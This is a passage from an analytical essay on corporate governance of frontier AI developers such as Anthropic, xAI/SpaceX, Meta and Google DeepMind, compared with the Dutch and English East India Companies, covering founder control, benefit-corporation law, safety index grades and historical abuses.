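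Critics who think the trustees are too weak have a worse case than in 2023 in some respects, since the trust now has the right to elect a majority of the board and its agreement is public. Their case is better in other respects, because the trust left a seat empty for months and lost a member to the company's management, and founders and employees acting together can overrule it. Effective supervision might leave few traces, since a director who privately persuades Amodei to run more tests will not announce it. The trustees address the public in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, twice as often as the law requires. A list of the decisions on which the company had consulted them would be more useful.

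The opposite risk, that the people overseeing a company may wreck it, seems remote at Anthropic. The trustees cannot give orders, and the board would probably hesitate to dismiss the chief executive without staff support, because when OpenAI's board did so in 2023, most employees threatened to leave and he was reinstated within days.

The founders' power is the most serious concern. They run the company, fill three seats on the board, decide the general vote and can block a sale. The trust's control of the board also helps them, because it exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, has joined that committee, which receives advance notice of the trustees' choices for new trustees. Vonk concludes that with shareholders sidelined, governments are the only outside check left.

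Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. On the record so far, the founders have been more cautious than investors would probably have wanted, and their control has helped safety more than harmed it. The structure depends on the founders remaining cautious. If they came to underestimate a danger, or decided that losing the race was worse, the trustees would have to recognise this, have four directors willing to act, and keep employees from siding with the founders.

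## SpaceX, Meta and Google: AI laboratories under controlling founders

Founders hold most of the votes at SpaceX, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's founders do too, but they share the choice of directors with a trust, and the other three companies have no such body. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but together still hold just over half of its votes.

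### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada as an ordinary corporation on 9 March 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) in SilverFlume, the state's business register. In April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in another charter amendment in May 2024 without announcing the change, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

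A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer in his suit against OpenAI for abandoning its mission, also described xAI as "a public benefit corporation" in May 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays a CNBC report that Toberoff seemed not to know xAI had given up that status.

Nevada requires benefit corporations to report on their public benefit every year and to make the report public, which is more than Delaware requires. MediaPost reports that xAI never delivered one. xAI was a benefit corporation for only about thirteen months, so it probably missed a single report. Nevada law lists a missing report among the grounds for a lawsuit, but Nevada Legislature's *NRS 78B.190* (2022) allows only the company itself, or someone suing on its behalf, to bring one. When a private company's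 controlling owner is also its chief executive, very few of those entitled to sue have a reason to do so.

A month after giving up its status as a benefit corporation, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. It had promised pollution controls, but they were not in place when CNBC reported on the site in 2025. The civil rights group NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act. A benefit corporation could have run the same turbines, though the timing looks bad, and neighbours could use the Clean Air Act whatever legal form xAI took.

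### What Nevada law changes

Nevada makes it very hard to hold a director personally liable. Under the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 78.138*, a plaintiff must overcome the presumption that the directors acted properly, then prove that they breached a duty and that the breach involved "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law". Some courts had allowed claims for gross negligence. The state's supreme court ended such claims in *Chur* in 2020, ruling that the statute is the only route to damages from an individual director (JD Supra, 2020).

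If employees warn that a new product will generate illegal images and the directors approve it without reading the warning, the directors are grossly negligent, but in Nevada they would owe no damages. If they had read the warning and approved the product anyway, a plaintiff might be able to show a knowing violation. Nevada's rule therefore gives directors little financial reason to find out about dangers.

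Delaware is less different here than it seems, because most Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Plaintiffs who sue for breach of the duty of oversight must show bad faith, which few can do.

The two states differ more over deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. A Delaware court often examines whether the price and the process were fair, although the state loosened this test in 2025. In Nevada, according to The D&O Diary, a controller's main obligation is to avoid pressuring directors into breaching their duties in a way that gives the controller a benefit other shareholders do not get. If a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal, the law presumes there was no breach.

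### The merger and the listing

Musk was on both sides of the deal when SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's parent as carrying billions of dollars of debt and earning little, with much of that income coming from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX paid in shares, valuing xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. xAI's owners therefore received roughly a fifth of the combined company, whose rocket and satellite businesses had few serious rivals.

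SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but two new Nevada entities, both majority-owned by Musk, were set up twelve days before the deal. The D&O Diary points out that routing the key approvals through them could have made Nevada's rules apply. Because both companies were private when they merged, Musk also avoided a public shareholder vote and most of the disclosure required of listed companies.

The merger's effect on xAI's incentives is mixed. SpaceX has far more to lose in a disaster than xAI had on its own, which gives it more reason to be careful unless it isolates xAI in a thinly capitalised subsidiary. But xAI's lenders, who might once have been able to demand changes, matter much less now that xAI has a rich parent.

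SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and more than 82% at the listing, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). He is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

Pension funds objected in a letter before the listing. They calculated that Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. They also wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he could be dismissed only if he voted against himself, because only Class B shareholders can dismiss him and he controls most Class B shares (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* confirms that his Class B shares alone elect a majority of the directors. He also fills the remaining seats as long as he has most of the combined vote. SpaceX has authorised 10 billion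 non-voting shares, so it can raise more money without weakening his control.

The Miami Herald reports that SpaceX shareholders must take any dispute to arbitration, with no class actions and no jury. Arbitration is usually private, so a safety dispute at SpaceX might never lead to the kind of public testimony that Musk's lawsuit produced about OpenAI.

### Grok's image tool

In August 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that allowed partial nudity. In late December, the social network X, which xAI owned, let users tell Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. Users told it to undress women and sometimes children, and Grok published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000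 that appeared to show children.

xAI has not said who approved the feature. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long objected to limits on Grok and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting some weeks earlier. Three people in senior safety roles left at about that time, without publicly giving a reason. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with Musk's public behaviour, since he joked about the images during the first days. Whoever approved the feature, he had the authority to keep it off X or to withdraw it within the hour.

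xAI had few internal checks to stop its AI from making fake nude pictures. The experts who reviewed its safety framework for the Future of Life Institute wrote that it "lacks a defined decision-making authority, and any advisory, audit, or oversight body". They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A better framework might still have missed the problem, because these documents mostly deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Ordinary product testing should have caught it, since people had been using AI to make such pictures for years.

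Investors did not intervene. On 6 January, when the scandal was already in the news worldwide, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

Governments acted within days of that announcement. On 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to request images in replies. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That evening X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters found in early February that Grok still sometimes made such edits, even when reporters wrote that the person had not consented.

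The company made the change itself, but the order of events suggests that it acted because of the bans and investigations. No director or shareholder is publicly known to have asked for the change. The wider restriction came about three weeks after the feature's release, although one man could have ordered it at any time.

### Meta's board and its chatbots

Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. The directors could in principle dismiss him as chief executive or refuse to release a model, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

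Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over decisions to release a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework or catastrophic dangers. The reports would go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, all of whom work for Zuckerberg. The institute also scored companies on whether employees can report senior executives through a separate channel, such as a board committee. Google and OpenAI received ten out of ten, while Meta and Anthropic received zero. Without such a channel, a board is likely to hear about dangers only from the executives responsible for them.

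Meta's best-documented AI safety decision was to let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The permission appeared in an internal rulebook, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing chatbots too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

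Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and deleted them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Within weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built better parental controls.

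Unlike xAI, Meta employed people to review the rules, and they approved them. It is hard to know whether they would have been stricter under a different chief executive, but staff who hear that the controlling shareholder finds safety boring have little reason to object. The press and a senator, rather than the reviewers, got the rules changed. In a separate case about children's safety, a jury finding cost Meta $375 million, less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. A penalty of that size will hardly influence an owner who cannot be dismissed.

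### DeepMind's attempt to leave

DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, spent years trying to free itself from its parent company's control. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, they obtained promises that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters because Musk was a member.

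The founders then sought a firmer arrangement, and the journalist Parmy Olson describes several of their plans in *Supremacy* (2024). At first DeepMind was to become one of the semi-independent companies under Alphabet, which Google created as its parent in 2015. Later the founders proposed a "global interest company", with independent directors on its board and Alphabet as its funder and customer. They considered making it a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails, so nobody can buy control of it.

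Alphabet never agreed to the plan proposed by DeepMind's founders. Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that the founders had argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Alphabet has not explained its refusal in detail, but the plan conflicted with its interests. It had covered DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 it wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. Under the plan, it would have kept paying while giving up control of a technology that was becoming central to its business.

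The founders also had little leverage. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind and supplied its computers, and no other funder offered anything comparable. They could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff later did, but Alphabet would have kept the laboratory. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with another research group to form Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models.

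Google DeepMind has internal committees instead of independence. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and Legg leads a second council on the dangers of highly capable AI. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute credits a recent revision with extending it to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but writes that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Google's executives can also rewrite the framework, and the institute's reviewers say the executives have in effect cancelled the commitments to pause in earlier versions.

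### The pledge against weapons

Google has already abandoned one promise to limit how its AI is used. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted those exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who had asked for a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google, co-wrote the accompanying blog post. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

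The pledge had an effect, since Google gave up a contract at the start and kept the pledge for more than six years. But Google's leaders could drop it without the agreement of anyone outside the company. They needed no shareholder vote, and no official could object, whereas California's attorney general could object if OpenAI broke the terms of its settlement.

A public benefit corporation would not necessarily have kept the ban on military uses. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed such bans on their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic has kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to drop them. Its leaders chose to refuse, but its charter would probably have allowed them to accept the Pentagon's terms, because the company's stated purpose does not mention weapons. To lock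 in a weapons ban, a company would have to write it into the charter and give someone else the power to block an amendment, which none of these companies has done.

### The case for founder control

People who favour founder control usually argue that it lets a company move faster. In *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* (2026), Sulaeman summarises Musk's supporters as arguing that the electricity grid is too slow, permits are too cumbersome and AI is too important to wait. Sulaeman replies that this speed shifts burdens onto communities, water supplies and the atmosphere.

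A better argument for founder control is that it could make a company safer. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can ignore a bad quarter and delay a model for a year. The public also knows whom to hold responsible. In an emergency, the founder can stop a product at once, without persuading a divided board.

Controlling founders can ignore bad quarters. Axios reported that SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the company still went ahead with its listing. A company that can absorb such losses could also afford long safety tests. But Musk has used this freedom mainly to expand quickly, and Zuckerberg pressed his staff to be less cautious with chatbots. Founders still compete with one another, and that competition may well be a stronger pressure than the one from shareholders.

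One person is clearly responsible, but only in the sense that everyone knows whom to blame. SpaceX's shareholders cannot remove Musk, sue him as a class or have a jury hear their claims. Because he owns 42% of the equity, he loses far more than a hired manager would when SpaceX loses money. But he does not bear the harm to people outside the company, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered.

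The most attractive part of the argument for founder control is that a founder can stop at once, and the Grok episode directly tests this. Musk had that power but for about three weeks did not fully use it. Anthropic's founders, who also control most votes, restricted a model in April 2026 although it cost them sales. In these two cases, whether founder control supported caution or carelessness depended on what the founders wanted.

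A founder with control can therefore be either much safer or much more dangerous than an ordinary board, and outsiders have to guess which before they know what decisions will come up. They have no remedy if they guess wrong or if the founder changes. This seems a bad arrangement for the public, who did not choose the founder and receive none of the returns. Other developers may also be exposed to this risk. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so Musk controls a supplier of one of his competitors.

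### What the AI Safety Index can and cannot compare

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most systematic comparison of these companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. The table shows the results for the five American companies. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, and the last column gives the institute's own rating of each company's whistleblowing policy.

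| Company | Legal form | Overall | Safety framework | Current harms | Governance | Whistleblowing policy (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC, with a trust | 2.66 | B− | B− | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | C− | D− | D+ | 4.7 |
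| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 0.65 | D | F | F | 1.0 |

The two public benefit corporations rank first and second among the nine companies. If legal form made no difference, this would happen only once in 36 times, so it is probably not a coincidence. But several factors other than legal form could explain it.

The index partly measures legal form itself, because its governance grade includes whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit, which automatically helps PBCs. Converting the letter grades to points and averaging the other five areas gives about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google almost disappears. Google scores twice as high as Meta, although both are ordinary corporations in which founders hold most of the votes. Something other than legal form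 or founder control must explain that difference, perhaps the research culture that DeepMind's founders brought with them.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then chose an unusual structure. They might have published just as much about their models as an ordinary corporation. With only two PBCs among the nine companies, no statistical method can separate the effect of the form from that of the people who chose it.

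Comparing one company's grades before and after it changed legal form would help show the effect of that form. xAI changed form in May 2024, but the institute did not publish its first index until that November, so there is no earlier grade to compare. xAI's recent fall from fourth place to seventh does not show the effect of legal form either, because the company was an ordinary corporation throughout. The institute had also added a measure of major incidents, on which Grok's images counted against xAI, and for the first time xAI had not answered the institute's questionnaire.

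The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so an open company can outscore a careful but secretive one. A company can also score well for its policies despite bad practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores nearly as well as OpenAI's, but the reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

Developers with different legal forms have acted much alike on pausing if their models become too dangerous, the promise that would be most expensive to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped this commitment, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies with a trust, a nonprofit parent or a controlling founder all retreated, which suggests that competition influenced the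 decision more than legal form did.

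## The Dutch and English East India Companies

Around 1600, the English and Dutch states each gave a single company the exclusive right to trade with Asia. Both were joint-stock companies, which raise capital by selling transferable shares to many investors. They had forts and soldiers as well as ships, and both eventually ruled over people who had no say in how the companies were run. Their owners, directors and governments fought for two centuries over who should control them.

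### One voyage at a time

In 1595, four ships left on the first Dutch expedition around Africa to Asia. Fewer than 90 of the roughly 240 men aboard came home. A round trip took well over a year, and often three. A merchant who funded a ship by himself earned nothing from it until it returned, and could lose his whole investment in one storm.

Merchants therefore shared the cost of each expedition. Some of them equipped the ships, sold the cargo when the ships returned, divided the proceeds and wound up the partnership. Anyone who distrusted these organisers could stay out of the next expedition. The system worked well at first. Those who invested in every early Amsterdam expedition earned an average of 27% a year, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010).

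Funding each voyage separately worked badly for anything that outlasted a voyage. A fort might protect trade for twenty years, but one voyage's investors would pay for it and later investors would get most of the benefit, so nobody wanted to build one. Dari-Mattiacci (2017), in *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation*, calls this a common-pool problem. Partners could promise to leave their money in for longer, but courts would not fully enforce the promise. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017), which Dari-Mattiacci wrote with three co-authors, argues that lasting capital therefore needed a change in the law.

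### The Dutch charter of 1602

By 1600, companies from several Dutch cities were competing for the same spices. The States General, the highest political body of the Dutch Republic, wanted them to fight Spain and Portugal instead of one another. In March 1602 it merged them into the United East India Company, often known by its Dutch initials, VOC.

The Dutch East India Company's charter barred all other Dutch ships, apart from a few with earlier permits, from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan for 21 years (Reynders, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). The company could make treaties in those waters in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers and appoint governors and judges. These officials swore loyalty to both the state and the company.

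Any resident could invest any amount in the Dutch company, which raised about 6.4 million guilders. Six regional chambers equipped their own ships and sold their own cargoes, while seventeen directors drawn from the chambers set policy for all of them. Amsterdam supplied 57% of the capital, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company*, but had only eight of the seventeen seats, so it could not outvote the others. The chambers shared only some of their risk. Schalk, Gelderblom and Jonker (2012), in *Schipperen op de Aziatische vaart*, found that a chamber was effectively bankrupt if its ships failed to return.

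Shareholders in the Dutch company had no vote. The charter named the first directors, who served for life, and provincial or city authorities chose their successors from lists the company proposed. Directors had to own shares, but they also earned a commission of 1% of the cost of each outward voyage and 1% of its returns. They could therefore earn well from an expensive fleet even if it made little profit.

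On paper, shareholders could withdraw their money after ten years, when the directors had to present full accounts, and were owed a dividend whenever the company's cash reached 5% of its capital. They could also sell their shares, which within about a decade was the only one of these rights they could still use in practice.

### War and the cancelled liquidation

The States General wanted a war in Asia, and the company's first fleet sailed with secret orders to attack. Its admiral could open them only after passing the Cape. Two prominent directors, Balthasar de Moucheron and Isaac le Maire, resigned in 1603 and 1605, probably because they thought the fighting would ruin the business. Another large investor, a Baptist named Pieter Lintgens, sold his shares because he objected to war on grounds of conscience. The share price fell from 140% of its original value in 1605 to 80% in 1606.

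By 1609, war was costing the company more than 400,000 guilders a year, and sales barely covered it, according to *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012). Cornelis Matelieff, a returning fleet commander, told the government that the company needed a permanent base in Asia. He proposed ignoring the liquidation due in 1612, because he saw that current investors would not pay for a base that only their successors would use.

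Le Maire protested to the republic's chief official in 1609 that this would be illegal and unfair. He complained that the company had paid no dividends, that its debts were growing and that its directors were enriching themselves. He was right about what the charter required, but he also had interests of his own. He wanted to trade in areas that the monopoly closed to him, and he sold company shares that he did not own, betting that their price would fall. The government responded by banning such sales.

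The directors tried to buy off the opposition. Between 1610 and 1612 they declared dividends of 162.5%, which equals the original investment plus ten years' interest at 6.25%. They did not have the cash, so they offered most of the dividends in spices. Many shareholders refused the spices, and some waited until 1616 or later for the last of their money. In July 1612 the States General cancelled the liquidation, and in November 1613 it excused the company from presenting accounts. The finances that Gelderblom and colleagues reconstructed suggest that the company could not have afforded to let its investors leave, although World History Encyclopedia attributes the cancellation to the company's "spectacular commercial success".

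The government knew the company could have been organised differently. In 1606 the province of Holland circulated a draft charter for a similar company in the Atlantic, under which shareholders would elect the directors and the company would keep separate accounts for trade and war. Later drafts dropped the shareholders' rights. When the VOC's own charter came up for renewal in 1622, shareholders published pamphlets demanding accounts and more power. The government promised them a committee to prepare accounts, but the directors obstructed the committee for several years until its members gave up.

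These shareholders complained mainly about money, but they also wanted less war, because war was expensive. The directors' independence from investors made the company more violent than its owners would probably have chosen.

### Who paid for the nutmeg

Nutmeg and mace grew only on the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch company pressed island leaders into agreements to sell only to the Dutch, at low prices. The islanders kept trading with English and Asian merchants, who paid more and brought food the islanders needed.

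Debt helped to pay for the conquest. Company directors were still personally liable for what they borrowed, which kept borrowing down. In 1611 the authorities in Zeeland had threatened some of them with prison over unpaid duties. In 1617 the chambers' directors agreed to share the liability, and by May 1620 the company owed about 5 million guilders. Over three years it sent 66 ships to Asia, together worth almost 17 million guilders, more than two and a half times its original capital.

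Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the governor-general, invaded the islands in early 1621 with more than a thousand soldiers. His men burned villages, drove people into the hills, where many starved, and shipped hundreds of captives to Java as slaves. He had more than 40 captured leaders executed. About 15,000 people had lived on the islands before the invasion, and historians usually estimate that no more than about a thousand remained. The company divided the land into plantations worked by enslaved people from elsewhere.

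The directors expressed some regret at Coen's severity, but they kept the islands, and he began a second term as governor-general in 1627. In 1623, when the company's debts had passed 8 million guilders, the directors declared themselves no longer personally liable for them. Shareholders had lost their right to withdraw their money and waited years for dividends, but the Bandanese lost nearly everything and had nobody to complain to. The company's own crews also suffered. Over two centuries, nearly a million people sailed to Asia on its ships and fewer than 400,000 sailed back. Some of the others settled there, but far more died.

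### The English company's slower start

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on the last day of 1600 and gave it a 15-year monopoly. At first the company raised money for each voyage separately, and from 1613 it raised money for several years at a time. The stock it launched in 1657 gradually became permanent, according to *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685* (Jennings, 2024).

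Dari-Mattiacci attributes the delay to politics. Merchants held much of the power in the Dutch Republic, whereas English investors had to fear that a monarch would seize the company's profits, so they kept the right to withdraw. They gave it up only after the Civil War had put the Crown under closer parliamentary control. The Dutch case does not fit this theory well, because the Dutch state took away its investors' right to withdraw. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* responds that later profits compensated them, but nobody could have guaranteed those profits in 1612.

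Jennings puts more weight on the company's internal politics. No copy survives of the charter that Oliver Cromwell granted in 1657, and Jennings doubts that it locked in shareholders' money, though historians have often credited it with doing so. Shareholders could withdraw their money in 1664, but none did, and a new agreement in 1665 probably ended that right. By then the company was also supplying the government with saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, and this made its monopoly safer.

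Permanent capital paid for forts as well as trade. The company valued its forts and other fixed property at £216,483 in 1678 and about £719,000 in 1685. Jennings argues that without permanent capital the company could hardly have become what the historian Philip Stern calls a "Company-State", a business that also governs.

Unlike Dutch shareholders, English shareholders elected their company's directors. Under rules adopted in 1657, votes rose with the amount of stock a person held, and by 1671 a small group of investors controlled the shareholders' meeting. By the 1760s, each shareholder with at least £500 of stock had only one vote. To gain more votes, rival groups divided large holdings among friends before elections.

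### Employees with businesses of their own

The company paid its staff in India very little. A junior clerk in Bengal earned £5 a year before allowances, and the company let employees trade within Asia on their own account to make up for the low pay. This private trade cost shareholders little while the company was one trading firm among many, but it became dangerous once the company had an army.

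The company's goods were exempt from customs duties in Bengal, and its employees claimed the exemption for their private trade too. This deprived Bengal's ruler, the nawab, of revenue and undercut local merchants. The quarrel contributed to a war in 1756 and 1757, which the company won, and caused a second in 1763. The company's officers also took large gifts from the rulers they installed. Robert Clive received about £234,000 after the first war, and a parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in such gifts made in less than a decade.

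The directors objected to some of this, but a letter took about six months to reach India, and the reply took just as long. In 1764 they ordered their staff to stop private trade within Bengal, but the next year Clive and his colleagues set up a salt monopoly for the benefit of senior employees. The shareholders had elected directors who could not control the staff, who were starting wars that the company had to pay for.

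### Bengal and the famine

In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where perhaps 20 to 30 million people lived. Clive forecast a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year. The share price rose sharply, and shareholders voted themselves higher dividends.

The rains failed in 1768 and again in 1769, and by early 1770 large numbers of people were starving. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, believed that at least a third of the population had died, which would be up to 10 million people. Modern estimates vary widely, and some are close to a million.

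The company worsened the famine that followed the drought. It forgave less than 5% of the land tax during the famine and added 10% for the following year. Its agents made survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. It bought rice for its troops, gave little to relief, and employed people accused of hoarding grain to sell at famine prices. By 1771–72 it was collecting slightly more than before the famine because, as Hastings told the directors, its officials had "violently kept up" the revenue.

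Even with this money, the company ran short of cash. Its army cost more than expected, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and it had paid dividends out of an expected surplus that turned out to be smaller. (Jennings found that a century earlier, between 1671 and 1676, it had borrowed to pay its dividends.) In the summer of 1772, during a banking crisis in London, the Bank of England refused to lend the company as much as it wanted. The company asked the government for help and received a loan of £1.4 million in 1773.

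### Ninety years of controls

Parliament tried a series of remedies after the company took over Bengal's taxes.

| Year | Years after 1765 | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | 2 | Limited dividends to 10% and took £400,000 a year from the company |
| 1773 | 8 | Lent money, limited dividends to 6%, created a governor-general and council for Bengal, banned gifts |
| 1784 | 19 | Put the company's political, military and tax decisions under a government Board of Control |
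| 1813 | 48 | Opened trade with India to competitors |
| 1833 | 68 | Ended the company's remaining trade and fixed its dividend at 10.5% |
| 1858 | 93 | Transferred the rule of India to the Crown |

The 1767 dividend limit kept money in the company but did not help Bengal. On capital of about £3.2 million, a 10% dividend came to £320,000, so the state was taking more out of the company than the shareholders were. A lower dividend would also have reduced the state's payment, which gave ministers a reason to want Bengal's taxes collected in full. A limit on profit does not make a company treat people better if the excess goes to those who are supposed to restrain it. In 1769 Parliament let the dividend rise by up to one percentage point a year, and it was back at 12.5% by the time the company ran out of money.

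The act of 1773 was better aimed, because it dealt with what officials did in India. But three of the four councillors it appointed detested Hastings, the first governor-general, and could outvote him, so members of the new government were in conflict for years. The 6% limit applied only until the company had repaid its loan. Parliament also doubled the stock needed for a vote to £1,000, which made elections harder to rig but gave no one in Bengal a say.

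The act of 1784, passed about two decades after the conquest, did the most to change conduct. Ministers could now read the company's political correspondence and alter its orders, and shareholders could no longer overturn decisions that the board had approved. From 1786 a new governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, banned tax collectors and other officials from private trade and raised their salaries enough to make the ban realistic. Open plunder by employees declined a great deal. But although the act declared that expansion in India was against the nation's wishes and honour, the company took most of the subcontinent over the next 70 years, with the knowledge of ministers and often their approval.

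Ending the monopoly changed who profited from trade but hardly affected how the company governed. Under the 1833 settlement, shareholders received 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes, whether the company ruled well or badly, so they no longer had a financial reason to influence how it ruled.

The Crown replaced the company's rule with its own after the great rebellion of 1857, in which the British nearly lost northern India. Deadly misgovernment continued under the Crown, and at least 5 million people died in the famine of 1876–78, while India exported grain and officials held back relief. Private ownership was therefore only part of the problem, because neither the company nor the Crown had to answer to the people it taxed.

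### The companies and AI developers compared

| | Dutch company | English company | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Charter with a monopoly, first for 21 years | Charter with a monopoly, first for 15 years | Ordinary company law, with no monopoly and no expiry |
| Capital | Permanent from 1612 | Permanent from the 1660s | Permanent, topped up with new shares and debt |
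| Limits on profit | None (a minimum payout, ignored) | Dividend limits from 1767 | None at present |
| Who appoints directors | Provinces and cities | Shareholders | Founders, a nonprofit or a trust, depending on the company |
| Who bears the worst losses | Conquered and enslaved people, crews | Indian taxpayers, crews | Mostly people outside the company |
| The state's role | Ally in war, source of subsidies | Borrower, customer, later supervisor | Customer and partial regulator |

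The companies' authority came from the state and expired unless the state renewed it. The Dutch government made poor use of this power in 1622, but Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away the English company's trade. AI developers do not need permission to continue existing. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, when two attorneys general were able to demand commitments.

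Permanent capital allowed the trading companies to build things that took decades to pay off, and they then needed ever more revenue to support what they had built. Anthropic also has permanent capital, and its commitments to buy computing power create similar pressure to increase revenue. AI investors are freer than Dutch shareholders were in one respect, since they knew from the start that they could leave only by selling their stakes.

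Parliament's limit on dividends was far tighter than OpenAI's former cap of up to 100 times the investment. A shareholder who bought at the original price and received 10% a year would have needed a thousand years to receive 100 times the investment. In both cases, money above the limit went to a body with power over the company, the state for the East India Company and the nonprofit for OpenAI. Events in Bengal are a reason to worry about that design even when the limit is low.

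The appointment of directors is where the history is most uncomfortable for AI governance. OpenAI and Anthropic let bodies other than investors choose directors, on the theory that investors would push for too much risk. The Dutch company's directors did not answer to investors either, and they fought more wars as a result, because the politicians who chose them wanted war. The English company's shareholders did choose its directors, and it conquered Bengal anyway. Freeing directors from investors helps only if those who appoint them care about the people in danger and can find out what is happening to them. (The parallel is imperfect, since Dutch directors also had to own shares, whereas Anthropic's trustees own none.)

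With both companies, most of the losses fell on outsiders, and the worst fell on people whom neither government represented. People harmed by an AI developer are better off if they live in a country with working courts and elections, but they still cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting their interests.

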